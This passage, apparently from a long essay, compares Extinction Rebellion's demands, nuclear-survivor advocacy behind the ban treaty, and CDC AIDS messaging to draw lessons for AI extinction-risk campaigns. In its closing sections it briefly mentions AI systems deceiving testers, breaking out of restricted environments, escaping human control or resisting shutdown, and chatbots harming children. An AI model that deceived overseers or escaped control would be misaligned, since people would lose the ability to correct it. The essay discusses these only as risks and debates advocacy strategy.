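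The research does not show this. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compiled data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, and Chenoweth later noticed that every campaign that mobilised at least 3.5% of a population had succeeded. Matthews (2020), in *Social movements and the (mis)use of research*, points out that all these campaigns aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or break away from a state. The data included no nonviolent campaign from the United States or the United Kingdom. Elected governments can also respond in ways that a threatened dictator often cannot, such as by meeting some of a movement's demands or giving its leaders official posts. Matthews, a member of XR in New Zealand, wanted the movement to consider other strategies.

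Chenoweth (2024) has since cautioned, in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, that the 3.5% figure is a statistic about past movements and not necessarily a guide to action. A movement in Bahrain failed even though more than 6% of the population took part at its peak, and most of the nonviolent mass movements that succeeded never reached 3.5%.

XR US also misunderstood what the 3.5% figure counts. The group wrote of sustained resistance, but according to Commons Library the figure counts people at a single peak event, usually a mass demonstration. Those people are usually a small part of a movement's supporters. Chenoweth warns that nobody knows whether the pattern will hold once campaigners aim for 3.5%. Rupert Read, a spokesperson for XR, said in 2019 that the movements that reached 3.5% had been trying to win over the public, not to reach that number.

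Few campaigns in a large democracy come close. Organisers of the "No Kings" protests against Donald Trump counted more than seven million participants in one round, which Talking Points Memo put at roughly 2% of Americans.

Without the threshold, Logan can no longer say that a campaign will fail unless it recruits a particular number of people, though he can still argue that bigger is better, since Chenoweth finds that large movements succeed more often. Chenoweth and Stephan also concluded that broad, diverse campaigns do better, but this does not settle the dispute, because Logan and Foytlin both wanted to broaden XR. Logan wanted to add conservatives, and Foytlin wanted to add people who had suffered most from pollution and floods.

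### "Most affected people and areas"

Fridays for Future, the movement that grew out of Greta Thunberg's school strikes, addressed the issue by adopting the term "most affected people and areas", or MAPA. Its newsletter *What is MAPA and why should we pay attention to it?* defines MAPA as everywhere in the Global South, together with marginalised communities anywhere in the world, such as women, LGBTQIA+ people, and Black and Indigenous people. The newsletter describes climate change as a global emergency that affects groups to different degrees.

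The movement used the term mainly to decide whose voices to promote. The newsletter urges activists to stop and listen, and to ask whether they are giving MAPA a platform. One of its examples is Lorena Luiza, a Brazilian activist whose country was burning from the Pantanal to the Amazon. This approach centres affected people in the message and, to some extent, in leadership. The newsletter also tells governments to consider unequal effects when making policy, but it asks for nothing as specific as the reparations XR US demanded.

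The definition is a very crude measure of who suffers most. If five-sixths of the world's people live in the Global South and half of the rest are women, it covers more than nine-tenths of humanity. It includes a wealthy rancher in Brazil, but not obviously a poor white man whose house floods in Louisiana. It works better as a list of people whom international climate politics has tended to ignore. The list's length doesn't matter much for that purpose, because a large majority of the world's people can go unrepresented at a conference.

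### What became of the groups

Carvalho and Gardner attribute the collapse of XR US as a national organisation to factional divisions, which left isolated local chapters and a few regional groupings. InfluenceWatch's *Extinction Rebellion US*, a profile critical of the movement, reports that the group lost its tax-exempt status in May 2021 after failing to file annual reports for three years. At least one of those reports was probably due before the split, so XR US may have been badly run before then. The New York chapter was still active in September 2025, when it blocked access to the headquarters of the media company Paramount, and Extinction Rebellion NYC's *Our demands* still listed the fourth demand in February 2026.

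XR America began without recognition from XR's global support team. The Bald Eagles chapter still had its demands online in April 2024, but it may have stopped meeting by then.

XR UK never adopted the fourth demand nationally and it declined too, so the demand did not necessarily cause XR US's decline. Hakimi Zapata reported in October 2020 that fewer people were coming to each wave of protest. In an informal poll of more than 1,500 members that year, nearly 80% wanted a demand on racial justice, though the organisers admitted that the poll had flaws. Hallam left to found another group. Between June 2021 and May 2024, the number of local chapters in Britain fell from 420 to 230, although some of the fall may reflect the removal of inactive groups from the list. At the end of 2022 XR UK suspended mass disruption, and CNN (2023) reported that it hoped to build its numbers and become more inclusive.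 Its *XRUK 2025-26 Strategy* kept the original three demands but conceded that Britain would not reach net zero by 2025.

Extinction Rebellion Netherlands, on the other hand, puts climate justice ahead of its other demands and, by its own account, keeps growing. But Dutch politics differs from American politics in many ways.

The pandemic makes all these histories harder to interpret. XR relied on crowds and mass arrests, and the American split became public in April 2020, when most people could not gather. XR America is also not a fair comparison with XR US, because it was newer, had no official standing, and lost access to the mailing list within two weeks of getting it. Its slogan would have been only one of many possible reasons for its success or failure.

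Some chapters have kept the fourth demand and remained active for years, so keeping it does not always make a chapter collapse. XR UK shrank without it, so leaving justice out of the national demands does not guarantee growth. The American case also suggests that the quarrel itself harmed the organisation, whichever side was right, since the national team spent part of that April trying to secure its own mailing list.

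### How far the comparison with AI goes

XR's early message was much like that of today's AI extinction-risk campaigns. Both warn that everyone could die and that there is little time, and both treat even a small chance of catastrophe as intolerable. The Intercept (2019) described an XR trainer in New York who cited a study giving a 5% chance that carbon dioxide could pose an existential threat by 2100. He told recruits that he would not board a plane with a one in 20 chance of crashing. A campaigner who quotes the 10% estimate for AI makes the same argument with a higher number.

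The comparison is weaker on the premise that everyone is equally affected. Climate change harms some people more than others, and this would remain true of its worst effects, because some people can escape floods, heat and hunger and others cannot. Few climate scientists predict human extinction, and mainstream climate science does not support Hallam's claim that everyone would die within 30 years. The "existential threat" in the trainer's study need not mean extinction either. XR America therefore applied the argument from universality to a danger that does not affect everyone equally. Someone who thinks Logan was wrong about the climate could still accept the argument about a superintelligence that kills everyone at once.

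Logan's strategic argument applies to AI much more easily because it does not depend on extinction. It concerns which demands drive supporters away, and would apply equally to a campaign about hospitals. So would Foytlin's reply that leaving a demand out can also drive people away.

XR Justice's argument applies only partly to AI. The group's members could point to communities that had fought polluters for decades, and to a plausible link between how those communities were treated and the emissions themselves. Present harms from AI have a comparable link to extinction if Kasirzadeh's accumulative route is real, but a much weaker one if the danger is a single system that escapes control.

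The remedies also differ in how many people they would affect. Reaching net zero by 2025 would have changed how almost everyone travels, heats their home and earns a living, so XR could hardly avoid the question of who should bear the burden. A pause on the most advanced AI would directly restrict only a few companies. Some people would still lose out, such as patients waiting for treatments that AI might speed up, but most people could keep using the AI systems they already have.

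## Survivors in the campaign against nuclear weapons

A large nuclear war would come much closer than climate change to killing everyone, so campaigners against nuclear weapons have had better grounds than Extinction Rebellion for saying that all of humanity shares one fate. They have also included people who lived through a small part of what the campaign fears. The best known are the hibakusha, the survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Others lived near the sites where governments have since tested more than 2,000 bombs.

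The movement against nuclear weapons has not always given survivors the same prominence. In the 1980s, campaigners in the United States talked mainly about what a nuclear war would do to everyone. The later campaign for a treaty banning the weapons started from the harm survivors had already suffered.

### The Nuclear Freeze

The Nuclear Freeze campaign grew out of an appeal that Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, wrote in 1980. Forsberg wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with checks against cheating. The appeal left existing weapons for later talks. This appeal resembles the demand for a pause on advanced AI more closely than any of Extinction Rebellion's demands do.

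Doctors toured the country telling audiences what one bomb would do to their own town, and Jonathan Schell argued in his bestseller *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) that a nuclear war might end the human species. Much of what the doctors knew came from studies of hibakusha, so their talks drew on the survivors' injuries even when no survivor was present. Some survivors spoke for themselves, including Senji Yamaguchi of Nihon Hidankyo, Japan's national survivors' organisation, who addressed the United Nations General Assembly in June 1982. But the Freeze's central demand included nothing for survivors, or for the people in Utah and Nevada who blamed their cancers on American tests and were then seeking compensation.

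On 12 June 1982, up to a million people marched through New York to a rally in Central Park. That was about 0.4% of Americans, roughly an eighth of the 3.5% figure. That autumn, nine of the ten states that voted on a freeze approved it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149.

The resolution did not bind the president, and the Senate rejected a freeze that October. Within weeks of passing the resolution, the House also released money for the MX, a new missile that a freeze would have stopped. Ronald Reagan, who opposed the Freeze, won 49 of the 50 states in 1984, and the superpowers never agreed to a freeze.

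In 1987, however, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles of short and medium range. The number of warheads worldwide peaked at about 70,000 in 1986, and *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (Perera, 2026) puts it at about 12,200 now. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives protesters much of the credit for Reagan's turn towards arms control, while others put more weight on the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The Freeze may therefore have achieved a good deal, even though it did not get what it asked for.

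Critics complained that the movement was too white and too middle-class. Vincent Intondi's *African Americans Against the Bomb* (2015) describes how Black-led groups had to fight for a share of the leadership of the June 1982 march. They wanted the march to oppose American military intervention abroad and to connect weapons spending with cuts to social programmes, whereas some of the mostly white peace groups wanted it to address only disarmament. The coalition held together, and Coretta Scott King spoke at the rally.

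The critics argued that the arms race harmed some Americans more than others even before any war began, because they relied on the programmes that were losing money. They also argued that the people harmed in this way had little say in the campaign. A person could accept both points and still believe that a nuclear war would kill everyone, whatever their race. However, the campaign's narrow demand probably helped it at the ballot box, because a voter in North Dakota, one of the nine states, could support a freeze without having any view on welfare.

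### From testimony to a treaty

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) began in Australia in 2007. Its founders came from the international doctors' movement active in the Freeze years, but the new campaign relied less on forecasts of a future war. NTI's *Risky Business* describes a decade of work by ICAN, other groups and governments without nuclear weapons to draw attention to what using and testing the weapons does to people. Hibakusha and people from test sites testified alongside scientists at three conferences that governments held on the subject in 2013 and 2014.

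In *Address to the opening session of the First Meeting of States Parties*, Fihn (2022), then ICAN's director, traced the treaty to the last of these conferences, in Vienna. When the conference ended, Austria launched a pledge to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and other governments signed up. Negotiations opened at the United Nations in 2017.

The people most affected influenced the treaty's wording. An early draft referred to hibakusha and victims of testing, and the Japan Times (2017) reported that a revised draft in June added Indigenous people harmed by nuclear activities, including Aboriginal Australians and Pacific Islanders. Chatham House's *Nuclear agreement breaks new ground on inclusion* (2024) quotes a statement from Indigenous-led organisations reminding the drafters that Indigenous communities "have borne the brunt of these deadly experiments". Chatham House credits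 the variety of people involved in the negotiations with producing a "remarkably progressive text".

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It forbids its members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from hosting another country's. The preamble refers to the "unacceptable suffering of and harm caused to the victims" of nuclear weapons, adding the word hibakusha in brackets. It also recognises the "disproportionate impact of nuclear-weapon activities on indigenous peoples".

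Another passage, reproduced in Hiroshima for Peace's *TPNW and Sustainability* (2022), joins in one clause two ideas that the argument from universality sets against each other: the consequences of nuclear weapons "pose grave implications for human survival" and have a "disproportionate impact on women and girls". These ideas are compatible because they apply to different events. According to a Finnish neurologist's speech for the doctors' group IPPNW (2026), studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors found women 52% more likely than men to develop cancer from the same exposure. That difference affects people who survive a bomb or live near a test site, but it would not matter in a war that killed everyone.

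### Duties to victims

The binding part of the text also requires members to help survivors. Under Article 6, set out in NPT Briefing Book's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), each member must help people under its jurisdiction who have been affected by the use or testing of nuclear weapons. The help must take account of age and gender, and includes medical care, rehabilitation, psychological support and measures to bring victims into social and economic life. Members must also take "necessary and appropriate measures" to clean up contaminated land under their control.

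This puts the first duty on the country where the victims live, whoever dropped or tested the bomb. Kazakhstan, a member, has to look after people near the site where the Soviet Union exploded more than 400 bombs. Kiribati, another member, has to deal with the legacy of British and American tests. One reason for this is that a government can run clinics only on its own territory. But the arrangement leaves the victims of a great power's weapons relying on a much poorer state.

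Article 7 is meant to spread the burden. Affected members have a right to seek help, and members able to give technical, material or financial assistance must do so. A member that has used or tested nuclear weapons must also assist the countries it harmed, but this duty currently applies to no one because no member is known to have done either. Countries such as Austria, Ireland and New Zealand therefore have to pay. If victims have a claim to repair, as AI data workers may have against AI companies, that repair is being funded by countries that did not cause the harm.

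Japan, where most hibakusha live, has not joined the treaty, so Article 6 does not require it to help them, although Japan has its own law on medical care and allowances for them. The Marshall Islands, where the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests, had not signed by March 2026 either. Members with the means to help victims are supposed to do so wherever the victims live, but Marshallese cancer patients cannot use the treaty to demand help from their own government.

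### The 2026 Review Conference

The treaty came into force in January 2021, and its members held their first Review Conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Setsuko Thurlow, who was 13 when the bomb destroyed Hiroshima and is now 94, spoke on the first day. Jiji Press's *Hibakusha Calls for Continued Efforts for N-Arms Abolition* (2026) quotes her as saying that the nuclear-armed states "keep the world as their hostage". Jiro Hamasumi, the 80-year-old secretary-general of Nihon Hidankyo, spoke the next day. His mother was three months pregnant with him when she lived through the bombing. In Jiji Press's *Hidankyo Official Urges Action for Nuke Abolition* (2026), he describes a choice between "humanity's destruction" and a path on which humans can "live as humans". The governor of Hiroshima and the mayor of Nagasaki also spoke.

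The survivors had the strongest claim to be the most affected, and they used their experience to argue that the same thing could happen to anyone. They did not ask listeners to care about Hiroshima instead of the rest of the world. Logan and Foytlin argued over Extinction Rebellion as if a campaign had to choose between a universal message and a focus on the most affected.

A session on helping victims followed on 2 December. Kawasaki (2026), in the newsletter *声を上げる世界の核被害者* (roughly, "The world's nuclear victims raise their voices"), lists speakers including an Aboriginal survivor of tests in Australia, a representative of Korean survivors of the atomic bombs, a test survivor from French Polynesia and a youth group from Kazakhstan. One organisation spoke for the children of hibakusha, and another supports Japanese fishermen caught in the fallout from an American hydrogen bomb. Even among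 survivors, some have been excluded. Tens of thousands of Koreans were in Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, and those who went home spent decades fighting for the support that survivors in Japan received.

According to Kawasaki, each topic had a little over an hour. The government chairing the working group reported first, other governments gave their views, and the campaigners and victims spoke last. The United Nations registered about 1,000 non-governmental participants, who held more than 80 side events, according to nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026). The victims were central to the message and had influenced the demands, but only governments took the decisions.

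The members adopted a declaration and nine decisions, all by consensus. One decision sets up a voluntary scheme, run by the UN, to match affected communities with offers of money from governments, charities and others. According to Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), the members put off creating an international trust fund for victims and contaminated land but pledged to work towards one. Perera adds that they formed a committee on the fund and adopted guidelines on assistance suited to victims' age and gender.

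A fund pools donors' money so that it can be shared out according to need, whereas under the matching scheme a community gets help only if a donor picks it. Matching may therefore favour places that are already well known or have an organisation able to fill in the forms. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that long-term finance is still unresolved.

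The issue had been raised well in advance. In May, BASIC's *Preparing for the First Review Conference* (2026) called the two articles a key test of the treaty and warned that too much attention to procedure could delay real help. In June, Khotcholava's *Steps Towards a Voluntary Trust Fund* (2026), written for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, examined ways of setting up the fund. According to Perera, the members will next meet in late November and early December 2028, when Thurlow would be 96.

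### What the survivors achieved

The nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, as they have the treaty from the start. None has given up a warhead because of the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* acknowledges that the treaty cannot eliminate any weapons by itself, but argues that it can strengthen the norm against using them. This is possible but very hard to check, because nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war for more than seventy years before the treaty existed.

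Survivors have not persuaded their own government either. Nihon Hidankyo won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024, and the Arms Control Association reported strong pressure within Japan for the government to attend the members' 2025 meeting as an observer. Japan did not attend, and its absence again in 2026 angered one survivor (Jiji Press, *A-Bomb Survivor Angry over Japan's Absence from N-Arms Ban Talks*, 2026).

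Germany observed the 2022 meeting, and its delegate's explanation for not joining the treaty shows a limit of survivor testimony. Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty* quotes him as saying that membership would "collide" with NATO's nuclear deterrence at a time when Russia had invaded Ukraine. An official can believe everything a hibakusha says about Hiroshima and conclude that deterrence is all the more necessary. Thurlow calls deterrence "utter insanity, illusion and delusion", and she may be right, but her experience of Hiroshima does not settle the question, because Japan had no nuclear weapons in 1945 and so the bombing was not a failure of nuclear deterrence.

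Survivors gave the campaign an authority that diplomats from Austria or Mexico could not have supplied, and the treaty would probably not have Articles 6 and 7 without them. The articles give members something useful to do while the main goal is out of reach. A clinic in Kazakhstan would be worth having even if every nuclear-armed state kept its weapons for another century. ICAN's president, Melissa Parke, also pointed to changes outside the treaty. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before the conference, and France widened its compensation law for test victims during the conference. Parke said both governments knew this was a key issue for the conference. That may have affected the timing, although veterans and Polynesians had been pressing those governments for many years.

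The survivors' campaign and the Freeze worked under different political conditions, so it would be a mistake to attribute the difference in their results to who was speaking. The Freeze put pressure on one nuclear-armed government during a frightening period of the Cold War, and American voters could punish politicians who ignored it. ICAN worked mainly through governments without nuclear weapons, which made a treaty much easier to get but much less likely to bind the states that had them. Neither campaign got the nuclear powers to accept its central demand.

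### Witnesses to a harm that has not happened

The hibakusha's knowledge is valuable because the bombs that hurt them are the same kind of weapon as the ones they warn about. Nuclear weapons are already known to cause burns, radiation sickness and the loss of hospitals, and they would do so again. By IPPNW's figures, the two bombings killed up to 200,000 people by the end of 1945 and destroyed 42 of Hiroshima's 45 hospitals.

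Survivors' experience covers only part of the nuclear threat. IPPNW's speech began with survivors' testimony and then turned to models of the larger danger, in which soot from burning cities blocks the sun, harvests fail and billions of people face famine. Two billion deaths would be 10,000 times the toll of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and no survivor has seen a nuclear winter. The group therefore welcomed a new United Nations scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. On extinction itself, nuclear campaigners depend on forecasts much as AI campaigners do, although survivors' testimony gives them firmer evidence to start from.

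The equivalent witness for AI would be someone who survived an incident in which a system escaped human control and killed people. No such incident is publicly known. Some people have experienced something that resembles part of such an incident, and how good a witness each would make depends on which part.

Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail after a false face match, can speak with authority about how officials treat a computer's answer. That bears on whether people would notice in time that a more powerful system was misleading them. He is a poor witness to the danger of a superintelligent machine, because the software that named him was weak and the harm came from police officers who trusted it too much. But if catastrophe came by Kasirzadeh's accumulative route, in which damage to institutions builds up over years, he would be a witness to an early stage of it.

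The parents who have sued chatbot companies come closer to being an AI equivalent of nuclear survivors. They allege that a system talked to their children in ways its makers should have prevented, which is a small version of a developer failing to control its product. The likeness is limited because a chatbot that discusses suicide is not resisting shutdown or pursuing a plan. People attacked by autonomous weapons have seen machines kill, but those machines were presumably doing what their operators wanted.

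Content moderators in Nairobi resemble uranium miners and weapons factory workers more than hibakusha, because their injuries come from helping to build and run the technology. *Survivors, Experts Call for Inclusive, Community-Centered Nuclear Justice at UN Forum* (Karim, 2026) quotes a speaker at a side event who had listened for years to survivors of the weapons' "use, testing, and production". Article 6 covers only use and testing, so even a movement that centred its victims left most production workers out of its main promise. An extinction campaign that doesn't mention moderators would be making a similar omission.

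The same speaker heard the same themes everywhere, including "secrecy" and "denial". People already harmed by AI are good witnesses on these themes. Megan Garcia, for example, can speak about the messages that Character.AI withheld. It would be dishonest for a campaign to present her as a survivor of a small AI apocalypse, and unnecessary, because what happened to her is relevant.

Suffering is also less useful as evidence about AI than about nuclear weapons. After 1945 nobody doubted that the bombs worked. Campaigners had to make people feel the weight of a danger they already believed in, and a survivor can do that better than a physicist. Most people who dismiss AI extinction agree that it would be terrible but think it will not happen. Somebody who has watched an AI system deceive its testers or break out of a restricted environment can tell them more about whether it could than somebody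 who has lost a job to AI.

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Petrov was not injured, but like the survivors he was a witness, because he knew how close a mistake had come. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s.

People in Petrov's position today are mostly engineers and safety testers, many of whom work for AI companies or under agreements with them. Few people would call them marginalised, but their employers can often stop them from talking. The hibakusha faced a similar problem at first, because the American occupation censored reports of what the bombs had done, and Nihon Hidankyo did not form until 1956. A campaign against extinction cannot present survivors, but it can demand that companies disclose such incidents and that the law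 protect employees who describe them.

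## AIDS campaigns that told everyone they were at risk

In 1987, American health officials began telling the public that anyone could get AIDS. They had much weaker grounds for this than campaigners against nuclear weapons had for saying that a large war would spare nobody. The officials' claim was true, because HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, spreads through sex, shared needles and infected blood, and from mothers to their babies. But most Americans with AIDS were gay men or had injected drugs.

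The message came from America Responds to AIDS, a campaign that the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, ran from 1987 to 1996. *Evolution of an Epidemic* (Davis, 2006) describes one of the first television advertisements, in which a young man with AIDS says that if the son of a Baptist minister from a rural area can get it, anybody can. A narrator concludes, "AIDS affects us all." Broadcasters donated the airtime. The CDC estimated that the average American aged 18 to 54 saw the advertisements at least 56 times in 33 months.

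In May 1996, Amanda Bennett and Anita Sharpe of the Wall Street Journal argued that this message was misleading and had sent prevention money to the wrong people. Their article, reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *The Wall Street Journal, by Staff*, reports that the CDC already had a fairly clear picture of the risks in 1987. A study then nearing completion put the risk from one heterosexual encounter without a condom at one in five million if the partner was outside the high-risk groups. The risk was as high as one in 50 for one act of anal sex with an infected partner or one injection with a contaminated needle.

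These two figures are not quite comparable, because only the second assumes that the partner or needle is infected. With an infected partner, vaginal sex carried a risk of about one in 1,000, and receptive anal sex a risk of between five and 30 in 1,000. Most of the gap therefore came from how common the virus was among a person's sexual or needle-sharing partners. The one-in-five-million figure implies that only about one in 5,000 partners outside the high-risk groups was infected.

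### Reasons for the universal message

The CDC had tried more direct warnings first. Walter Dowdle, who had helped to create its AIDS office, wanted to address the groups at highest risk, but television networks refused advertisements that recommended condoms. The White House also had to approve all official material on AIDS. A brochure that mentioned condoms went there in 1986 and never left review. Senator Jesse Helms was also blocking campaigns aimed at gay men.

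Officials also hoped to reduce stigma. In a 1987 Gallup poll, a quarter of Americans thought employers should have the right to fire people with AIDS, and 43% considered the disease a punishment for moral decline. Davis cites a finding from the same period that 54% wanted infected people to carry a card saying so. Gay and minority organisations were uneasy about a campaign that would link them more closely to AIDS.

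Officials also doubted that heterosexuals would pay for research and prevention if they thought their own families were safe. Steve Rabin, an openly gay advertising executive whom the CDC had hired, ran focus groups in half a dozen cities and found that people mostly regarded AIDS as somebody else's problem. Dowdle recalled that AIDS fell "way down the ladder" of people's priorities as long as they saw it as a disease of gay men or drug users. The CDC planned its campaign on the assumption that people would care most about a danger to themselves, which is what Torres later said about powerful people and AI extinction.

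Some CDC scientists also had a medical reason for warning everyone. HIV was spreading among heterosexuals in Africa, and they feared it might do the same in the United States. If it had, warning everyone early would have saved many lives.

The CDC put people from the groups at highest risk at the centre of its message but left out what had put them at risk. The advertisement with the minister's son did not mention that he was gay, so a young gay man could not have learned from it that he was in much more danger than his parents. A brochure that the government posted to 117 million households in 1988 showed a woman with AIDS saying that it was an "us" disease, but did not disclose that she had shared needles. The brochure did explain the dangers of anal sex and drug use, but the first advertisements had given no specific advice on avoiding infection.

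### Where the prevention money went

By 1996, gay men and people who injected drugs made up 83% of reported AIDS cases in the United States, yet the CDC's $584 million prevention budget included no money specifically for gay and bisexual men. Federal money could not pay for needle exchanges. Testing was the CDC's biggest prevention programme, at about $136 million in 1995. Only 13% of the 2.4 million tests at government-funded sites in 1994 went to gay or bisexual men or people who injected drugs.

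A study of California's AIDS prevention spending between 1989 and 1992 found a similar mismatch. Men who had sex with men accounted for 85% of AIDS cases, but programmes aimed at them received 9% of the state's prevention money. The share spent on women rose from 13% to 29%, although HIV rates among women of childbearing age stayed below one in 1,000.

Bennett and Sharpe also explain how this happened. For every funding proposal for a high-risk group, California received two for low-risk groups, many of them to educate college students. Wayne Sauseda, who ran the state's AIDS office, said it was hard to take money away from organisations that already had grants. In Oregon, people at low risk flooded the clinics after the basketball player Magic Johnson announced in 1991 that he had caught HIV from heterosexual sex. The CDC had spent years making low-risk people feel endangered, and money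 went to people who felt that way and knew how to apply.

The advertisements took very little of the money. Davis puts the cost of developing the campaign at $7.36 million by 1992, far less than the CDC later spent on testing in a single year. If the message diverted resources, it did so by changing what voters, officials and applicants wanted.

The spending figures show only roughly how badly officials targeted prevention money. That money should go where HIV is spreading now, whereas AIDS case counts show where it was spreading about ten years earlier, because AIDS usually takes that long to appear after infection. General programmes also reach some gay men whom the accounts do not identify. But these problems cannot explain a gap as wide as California's, since gay men, drug users and their sex partners still made up most of the roughly 40,000 Americans expected to catch HIV in 1996.

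James Kahn, an epidemiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, used a model to estimate that $1 million spent on a high-risk population prevents 150 infections over five years, while the same sum spent on a low-risk population prevents two or three. By that estimate, moving $10 million from low-risk to high-risk populations would have prevented more than 1,400 additional infections. The return would presumably have fallen once outreach workers had found the people who were easiest to reach, but it would have had to fall very far before testing students became a better use of the money.

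It is harder to say whether gay men and drug users lost out overall, because the budget was growing. The CDC's prevention money rose from $136 million in 1987 to $304 million in 1988. If all of the $136 million would have gone to the groups at highest risk, they needed 45% of the $304 million to be no worse off. If politicians would have let only a fifth of the $136 million reach them, they needed only 9%. The second assumption is probably closer to the truth, given what Helms and the White House were blocking at the time.

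It is also doubtful how much of the growth the campaign caused. The 1988 federal financial year began in October 1987, the month the first advertisements appeared. If the budget figures are for financial years, much of the increase was probably under way before the advertisements could have changed anyone's mind.

The universal message may not have caused the mismatch either. The CDC chose it partly because politicians would not pay for needle exchanges or gay organisations, and those politicians would have withheld the money whatever the advertisements said. In 1996 a member of Helms's staff was still objecting to money for "gay-activist groups".

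### Replies to the criticism

Helene Gayle, who ran AIDS prevention at the CDC, agreed that money should increasingly go where the epidemic was, and said the agency was giving communities more freedom to decide how to spend it. But she defended the 1987 decision, saying that the disease had caused great fear and confusion and that the public needed a basic understanding "before we could go for the jugular". That would justify a universal message for a year or two, but nine years later the CDC was still aiming its main education campaign at young adults in general.

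John Ward, who ran the CDC branch that counted AIDS cases, saw little harm in "slightly exaggerating" the risk, since it might persuade someone to use a condom. The medical ethicist George Annas argued against this kind of reasoning, saying that people who stop trusting health officials take a long time to believe them again. Don Des Jarlais, who studied drug use at a New York hospital, wanted officials to be candid because "you can't build a good prevention program on bad epidemiology". He held this view despite knowing of a real fear that Congress would cut AIDS funding instead of redirecting it if most Americans learned how low their risk was.

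Many researchers and activists were uncomfortable with the article. Benowitz reported in *AIDS Researchers, Activists Wary Of Newspaper Article's Message* that they did not consider the CDC's work with the general public a waste. Gayle argued there that nobody could have predicted the course of the epidemic. This is a fair defence of the campaign as a precaution, though by 1987 the CDC's own scientists had a good idea of who was most at risk.

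Britain had the same argument that summer. *Aids adverts target gays for first time* (Hunt, 1996) reported complaints from right-wing commentators that the government had wasted £1.5 billion on educating heterosexuals who were never at risk. One of them had edited the Sunday Times, which had run a long campaign claiming that HIV did not cause AIDS. The infection figures partly supported the critics. Since 1982, 16,303 gay and bisexual men in Britain had tested positive, compared with about 5,000 people infected through heterosexual sex, most of whom had had high-risk partners or caught the virus abroad.

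James Taylor, of the charity Gay Men Fighting Aids, agreed that emphasising the threat to heterosexuals had been a way to get money out of the government. He said the government would have funded the fight against the epidemic among gay men only if the disease looked likely to reach "Middle England". The commentators thought gay men had gained from the universal message at the taxpayer's expense, while the Wall Street Journal thought American gay men had lost by it. Both could be right if more of the money reached gay men in Britain than in America.

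Public health experts replied that Britain had acted early, with hard-hitting campaigns aimed at heterosexuals, gay men and drug users, and now had the lowest infection figures in western Europe. About 9,000 people had died of AIDS there, compared with 318,000 in the United States. The US had roughly four times the population, so an American was about nine times as likely to have died of the disease. But both countries told the general public that it was at risk, so that message cannot explain the difference. Hunt points to how soon each country started.

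Nick Partridge, chief executive of the Terrence Higgins Trust, Britain's best-known AIDS charity, rejected the choice the critics offered. As the trust launched its first mass-media campaign for gay and bisexual men, he said it would keep working with young people and drug users, as it had since 1982. He argued that Britain needed a broad approach because it had an epidemic among gay men and "the potential for an epidemic in heterosexuals". Partridge was more accurate than either slogan because he distinguished between the two groups' levels of risk.

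The complaint continued in the United States after the campaign ended. In 2009, HIV Plus reported that only four of the 49 prevention approaches the CDC had approved were aimed at men who have sex with men. Jim Pickett of the AIDS Foundation of Chicago told a New York newspaper that officials had taken the "politically expedient path" of telling people they were all at risk.

### People with AIDS in decisions about AIDS

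In 1983, four years before the first CDC advertisement, a group of people with AIDS interrupted a health conference in Denver to set out who they thought should speak about the disease. Their statement became known as the Denver Principles. In the version published by the National Association of People with AIDS (NAPWA), they condemn the label "victims" because it implies defeat. They urge people with AIDS to choose their own representatives, plan their own strategies and sit on the boards of organisations that serve them. They also want a place at every AIDS forum "with equal credibility as other participants".

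This is centring in the sense of leadership, and it applies to everyone with the disease. A schoolboy infected by a blood product would have had the same claim to a seat as a gay man in San Francisco. The authors also accepted duties, advising people with AIDS to give up high-risk sex and tell potential partners about their health. In a couple of lines, they gave the kind of practical advice that the CDC's first advertisements would leave out.

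On 1 December 1994, 42 governments signed a declaration in Paris that combined a universal message with a commitment to the people most affected. *From Principle to Practice* (Van Roey, 1999) prints the full text. The declaration calls AIDS "a threat to humanity" that "concerns all people without distinction", and it promises to fully involve people with HIV in making and carrying out public policy. It mentions women, children, young people and migrants by name, but never gay men or people who inject drugs.

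Activists did not expect much from the AIDS pact that 42 nations signed in 1994. *42 Nations Sign Symbolic AIDS Pact* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reports that Yolanda Simon, a Caribbean delegate who had HIV, told the governments she was tired of lip service and asked what they would do after signing. The United States signed but kept requiring special visas for visitors with HIV. Its health secretary, Donna Shalala, explained that no declaration could override laws made by Congress.

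Simon had reason to ask. Five years later Van Roey, writing for UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, found that governments had done little to keep the promise. Van Roey ranked the involvement of people with HIV in six levels. At the lowest, they are only an audience for other people's messages. Two levels higher they are speakers, who appear in campaigns or at meetings but have no real power, which often looks like tokenism. The minister's son in the CDC's advertisement was a speaker in this sense. At the highest level, people with HIV make decisions, and their views count as much as anyone else's.

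The evidence that activists' involvement changed how researchers tested drugs is stronger than the evidence that it produced the drugs that worked. In October 1988 the protest group ACT UP besieged the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, to demand quicker access to experimental treatments. Over the next few years the FDA let some patients take them without joining a trial, and the government's AIDS trials network gave activists places on its committees. In *The Crisis in AIDS Research*, written before effective treatment arrived, the activist Mark Harrington called many of the activists' dealings with researchers "historic". He was praising his own movement, but he also admitted that recent trials had been disappointing.

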